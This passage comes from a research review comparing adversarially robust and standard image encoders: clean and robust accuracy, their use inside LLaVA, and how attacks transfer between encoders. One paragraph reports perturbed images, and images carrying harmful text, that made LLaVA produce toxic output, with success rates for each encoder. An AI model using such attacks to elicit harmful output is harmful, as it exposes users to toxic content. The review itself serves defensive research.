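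The largest AdvXL model, a ViT-g, reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. It took about 12 times the compute of the best previous robust model, which had 59.6% robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues estimate that training with full-size images and strong attacks throughout would have taken another 20 times as much. Synthetic images are another possible source of data, but *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that the loss can oscillate at this scale, leading to overfitting.

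The original objection to robust backbones no longer applies to these models. The ViT-g has higher clean ImageNet accuracy than any standard network in Kornblith and colleagues' 2018 comparison. If Salman and colleagues are right that accuracy and robustness each help transfer, a network this accurate and robust should be an excellent backbone. However, Wang and colleagues tested the ViT-g only on ImageNet-1k and didn't train a standard version on the same data.

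### Clean accuracy of robust and standard CLIP models

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence on new tasks in *Double Visual Defense*. They trained a robust CLIP model, ΔCLIP, on DataComp-1B, using two to four attack steps and increasing the image width from 112 to 336 pixels during training. Training took about a week on a TPU v4-512 pod, a large cluster of Google's AI chips.

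The evaluation was zero-shot, meaning the model had no training on the new task. CLIP's text encoder turns each class name into a vector, and the model predicts the class whose vector best matches the image features. The text vectors thus act as a ready-made linear head on a frozen backbone.

The table compares ΔCLIP with OpenAI's standard CLIP and with FARE, a method that adversarially fine-tunes the standard CLIP on ImageNet while keeping its features close to the originals. The cells for FARE and ΔCLIP give clean / robust accuracy, with robust accuracy measured at 4/255 using an attack that combines two parts of AutoAttack. Standard CLIP's robust accuracy is zero on every dataset.

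| Dataset | Standard CLIP, clean | FARE | ΔCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 | 83.4 | 84.7 / 64.0 | 85.1 / 80.4 |
| Cars | 79.4 | 63.8 / 12.7 | 91.7 / 88.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9 | 76.3 / 27.2 | 95.1 / 68.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.4 | 55.2 / 16.3 | 78.1 / 43.8 |
| DTD | 55.7 | 43.8 / 17.3 | 60.0 / 45.4 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 61.4 | 18.2 / 11.1 | 37.8 / 5.0 |
| Aircraft | 33.3 | 22.0 / 2.4 | 40.3 / 30.4 |
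| Flowers | 78.2 | 58.0 / 12.2 | 77.0 / 66.8 |
| Pets | 93.6 | 87.1 / 50.8 | 92.1 / 78.6 |
| **Mean** | **72.7** | **56.6 / 23.8** | **73.0 / 56.3** |

ΔCLIP has about the same average clean accuracy as standard CLIP and is far more robust. FARE, which is briefly fine-tuned on ImageNet with adversarial training, loses 16 points of clean accuracy and is less than half as robust as ΔCLIP. Wang and colleagues think it overfits to ImageNet. Adversarial prompt tuning, which trains a few text vectors and leaves the image encoder unchanged, has a similar problem. In *Learning What Not to Learn*, Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) found that as training continues, loss under attack stays stable on the classes used for tuning but rises on other classes.

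Adversarial training may still reduce accuracy despite the equal averages, because ΔCLIP's ViT-H has about twice as many parameters as the standard model's ViT-L and was trained on different images, partly with synthetic captions. Pretraining data alone can produce large differences on individual datasets. OpenCLIP, a standard ViT-L trained on LAION-400M, gets 89.6% on Cars and averages 73.4% over the nine datasets.

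Robust ResNets had gained 14 to 21 points on the CIFAR datasets in linear probing. In zero-shot classification, ΔCLIP gains only 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.7 on CIFAR-100, even with the larger network. The two tests differ, but the results hint that the gain shrinks once the standard encoder has been trained on hundreds of millions of varied web images, many of them probably small or blurry.

ΔCLIP also has poor clean and robust accuracy on satellite images. Large-scale adversarial pretraining evidently doesn't guarantee robustness on images unlike those in the pretraining set.

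### Robust encoders frozen inside vision-language systems

LLaVA answers questions about images. An image encoder produces features, a small network called the projector converts them into input for a language model, and the language model writes the answer. Usually, the encoder stays frozen while the projector and language model train on clean images. This resembles linear probing, except that the part trained on top of the encoder has several billion parameters instead of a single linear layer.

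*Double Visual Defense* used ΔCLIP as the image encoder in LLaVA. *Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) did the same with AdvXL's ViT-g. The table gives each clean score, followed after a slash by the score under ℓ∞ attacks of 4/255. Caption scores are CIDEr, which measures agreement with human captions and can exceed 100. Scores on questions are accuracy in per cent.

| Study | Encoder | COCO captions | Flickr30k captions | VQAv2 questions | TextVQA (reading text in images) |
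|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Double Visual Defense* | Standard CLIP | 121.7 / 4.4 | 78.8 / 2.3 | 71.5 / 0.3 | 37.0 / 0.0 |
| | FARE | 106.8 / 52.8 | 62.6 / 30.0 | 66.4 / 30.5 | 26.2 / 10.2 |
| | ΔCLIP | 120.1 / 100.1 | 80.0 / 62.2 | 74.8 / 59.6 | 42.7 / 29.8 |
| *Robust-LLaVA* | Standard CLIP | 126.5 / 3.6 | 85.9 / 1.5 | 75.7 / 0.5 | 44.1 / 0.0 |
| | FARE | 117.3 / 35.1 | 68.1 / 18.5 | 66.6 / 28.9 | 33.4 / 9.7 |
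| | AdvXL ViT-g | 110.4 / 76.6 | 65.2 / 38.8 | 68.0 / 49.3 | 24.3 / 14.5 |

In both studies, the large robust encoders keep most of their score under attack, while standard CLIP keeps almost none. The robustness survives even though the very large language model on top of the encoder is trained without attacked images. Shafahi and colleagues had found the same on a much smaller scale when they added layers to a frozen ResNet-50.

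The clean scores are harder to interpret because ΔCLIP takes images 336 pixels wide, while the standard CLIP it beats on three of the four tasks appears to be the 224-pixel version. *Double Visual Defense* also tests the 336-pixel standard CLIP on seven benchmarks of question answering, perception and hallucination, including VQAv2 and TextVQA. That encoder is half the size of ΔCLIP but scores higher on all seven, by less than two points on each of the five question-answering sets.

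AdvXL's encoder loses far more clean performance than ΔCLIP's, including 20 points on TextVQA. AdvXL's long first training stage used images only 84 pixels wide, in which most text is illegible, and its final stage used ImageNet labels. ΔCLIP trained on larger images and kept learning from captions. These differences could explain why ΔCLIP reads text better, but no one has tested them separately.

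Malik and colleagues also tested a robust ViT-B trained only on ImageNet. Under a weaker attack at 4/255, its COCO score fell from 77.3 to 53.5, keeping 69% of its clean value, compared with 84% for the ViT-g. A standard ViT-L pretrained on ImageNet-21k fell from 106.5 to 6.7. Robustness therefore transfers to this kind of system without pretraining on a billion images. The larger model and dataset mainly give the system a much higher clean score.

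Adding a second encoder to LLaVA alongside the ViT-g improved its clean performance but made it less robust. With standard CLIP as the second encoder, LLaVA's COCO score was 125.9 on clean images but 18.1 under attack, compared with 93.2 under attack for the ViT-g alone. The attacker only has to change the CLIP features, which the language model has learned to rely on. The effect was smaller when FARE was the second encoder.

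A robust encoder can also limit attacks that aim for harmful output. Malik and colleagues altered images by up to 16/255 to make LLaVA produce toxic text in response to about 1,200 prompts. LLaVA did so 573 times with standard CLIP, 274 times with FARE and 139 times with the ViT-g. When the images instead contained harmful words as visible text, the attack success rate fell from 62% with standard CLIP to 48% with the ViT-g. This smaller improvement is weak evidence of robustness, because the ViT-g is much worse at reading text.

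Robustness to natural corruptions did not improve. Malik and colleagues measured how far the COCO score fell between the mildest and most severe versions of 15 corruptions. Standard CLIP had the smaller relative drop on ten of them, including fog (14%, against 57% for the ViT-g) and low contrast (31% against 96%). The ViT-g did better on several kinds of noise and on JPEG compression. Malik and colleagues emphasize the ViT-g's lead over FARE, but standard CLIP would be the better choice for a developer concerned only with bad weather.

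*Double Visual Defense* then trained the rest of LLaVA adversarially too, using LoRA for the language model and a low learning rate for the encoder. Training with attacks of strength 8/255 raised VQAv2 accuracy under attacks of that strength from 41.1% to 52.4%, but lowered clean accuracy from 74.8% to 69.5%. The same training collapsed when it started from standard CLIP, much like the failed LoRA runs on standard ImageNet backbones. The gradual attack schedule that made full fine-tuning of CLIP work might also help here.

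### Does scale alone make standard models robust?

Two 2025 studies might seem to suggest that it does, or that training without labels does. Neither measures mainly the worst-case attacks discussed above.

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Their six groups of "attacks" are random perturbations, two types of geometric masks over the image, inserted objects, corruptions such as blur, and changes of artistic style. None uses the tested model's gradients or limits how visible the change may be. The score is the share of images the model classified correctly before the change but gets wrong after it.

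They fitted this line for a dataset of N images:

$$\text{failure rate in per cent} = 55.53 - 3.16\,\log_{10} N .$$

Training on ten times as many images thus goes with a failure rate about 3 points lower, and going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images goes with a drop from 36% to 23%. In a separate fit for model size, the failure rate falls by 13 points when the number of parameters is ten times as large. Larger models also tend to have larger datasets (the correlation is 0.59), so neither fit separates the effect of model size from that of dataset size. Data quality matters too, since DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, had the lowest failure rate, 10.3%, even though some models that nearly matched it had trained on about 155 times as many images.

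This is useful evidence about occlusion, corruption and style, but weak evidence about deliberate attacks on a known model. Belousov and colleagues ruined DINOv2's segmentation with only a small PGD perturbation. Standard CLIP, trained on 400 million images, had zero robust accuracy on all nine datasets above. Nothing in these results suggests that another tenfold increase in data would change this. There seem to be no comparable published results for DINOv3.

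Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, studied the training objective instead of scale. They compared seven self-supervised ResNet-50s with a supervised one, all trained on the same ImageNet images, so their comparison is much better matched than most in this section. Their attacks include gradient-based perturbations computed separately for each image, and universal perturbations, which apply one fixed change to every image in a dataset.

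All seven self-supervised backbones scored higher under attack than the supervised one when linearly probed on new classification tasks. The best, MoCo v3, averaged 80.5% on clean images and 40.3% under attack, compared with 74.6% and 31.2% for the supervised network. The averages under attack combine strong attacks with weaker universal ones, so the 40.3% is not comparable with the robust accuracies of adversarially trained models.

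Most of the advantage disappeared in other settings. Full fine-tuning narrowed the gap considerably. With frozen backbones, attacks reduced segmentation scores from 74–78% to 16–21% for all eight networks, and detection scores from 86–88% to 13–22%. Self-supervised training gives a modest advantage in some tests, but it doesn't replace adversarial pretraining.

### Attacks that work on several robust encoders

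*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, July 2026) reported a possible drawback of robust models. Wang and colleagues computed attacks on one model and tried them unchanged on others, using only images that every model had classified or answered correctly. Attacks transferred more readily from one robust model to another than from a standard model to a robust one.

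They tested this in LLaVA by swapping the image encoder and leaving the rest the same. FARE, TeCoA and SimCLIP are three robust versions of CLIP. The table shows the share of answers that became wrong at 4/255, in per cent:

| Attack computed on | Standard CLIP | FARE | TeCoA | SimCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CLIP | 35.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| FARE | 2.2 | 13.8 | 7.0 | 11.6 |
| TeCoA | 0.8 | 6.4 | 13.8 | 6.2 |
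| SimCLIP | 2.4 | 11.8 | 6.0 | 12.8 |

An attack designed for FARE works almost as well on SimCLIP as a direct attack. Across all pairs of robust encoders, transferred attacks succeed 43% to 91% as often as direct ones. Attacks designed for standard CLIP almost never work on the robust versions.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to robust models being sensitive to similar parts of an image. For each colour value, they recorded whether the gradient was positive, negative or close to zero. The resulting maps agreed fairly well between robust models and hardly at all between standard ones. Robust models mostly respond to the regions that contain the object, so they have fewer places to attack, and these are more often the same from one model to another.

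However, the three robust encoders all started from the same CLIP weights. Shared weights alone can't explain the result, since standard CLIP has those weights too and attacks crafted on it don't transfer. But starting from the same weights and fine-tuning in similar ways may exaggerate the effect. Among four robust ImageNet classifiers with different architectures, transferred attacks succeeded on only 5.8% of images on average, compared with 30.2% for direct attacks.

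Malik and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. On COCO captions, attacks crafted against FARE had only about 6% of the effect on AdvXL's ViT-g that direct attacks had. Attacks transferred between AdvXL's ViT-g and ViT-H, which share a training recipe but not weights, had 15% to 20% of the effect of direct attacks. Separately trained robust encoders thus share some weaknesses, but far fewer than variants of one model do.

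The practical concern is that many products may build on one public robust encoder. If a product uses it unchanged, an attacker can download it and attack its features directly. If the developer fine-tunes a private version, attacks developed on the public one may still work against it. Switching at random between several robust variants of the same model would add little protection.

Sharing a standard encoder is no safer than sharing a robust one. A direct attack on standard CLIP succeeded on 35% of questions in these tests, more than twice as often as any attack on the robust encoders, and the stronger attack in *Robust-LLaVA* left it with almost no correct answers. The finding is a reason to train robust encoders independently and on different data, and to test new ones against attacks computed on related public encoders, rather than to go back to standard encoders.

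### What a matched comparison would need

No study here compares robust and standard encoders that were pretrained on hundreds of millions of images and differ only in adversarial training. The largest roughly matched comparison, by Ngnawé and colleagues, uses two Swin-B backbones pretrained on about 14 million images. After adversarial fine-tuning, the robust backbone still had much higher robust accuracy. Their results don't cover clean accuracy after standard fine-tuning, the measure used in the original claim about better transfer.

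A fair test would train robust and standard encoders with the same architecture, images, captions, loss, image sizes and starting weights. It would include two standard encoders, one trained on as many images as the robust encoder and one trained with as much compute, because standard training can process more images with the compute that robust training uses to generate attacks. The test should then compare all three encoders by linear probing and full fine-tuning on the same datasets, with an equally thorough hyperparameter search for each. Several pretraining runs per encoder would show how much the results vary by chance.

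AdvXL's recipe makes a first comparison feasible. Repeating its ViT-L run on ImageNet-21k without the attacks would produce a standard counterpart with less compute than the robust original required. Both models could then be tested on the 12 datasets used by Salman and colleagues to see whether their result holds with ten times as many pretraining images. DINOv3 would first need an adversarially trained counterpart, and the harder part of building one would be matching the original's training data.
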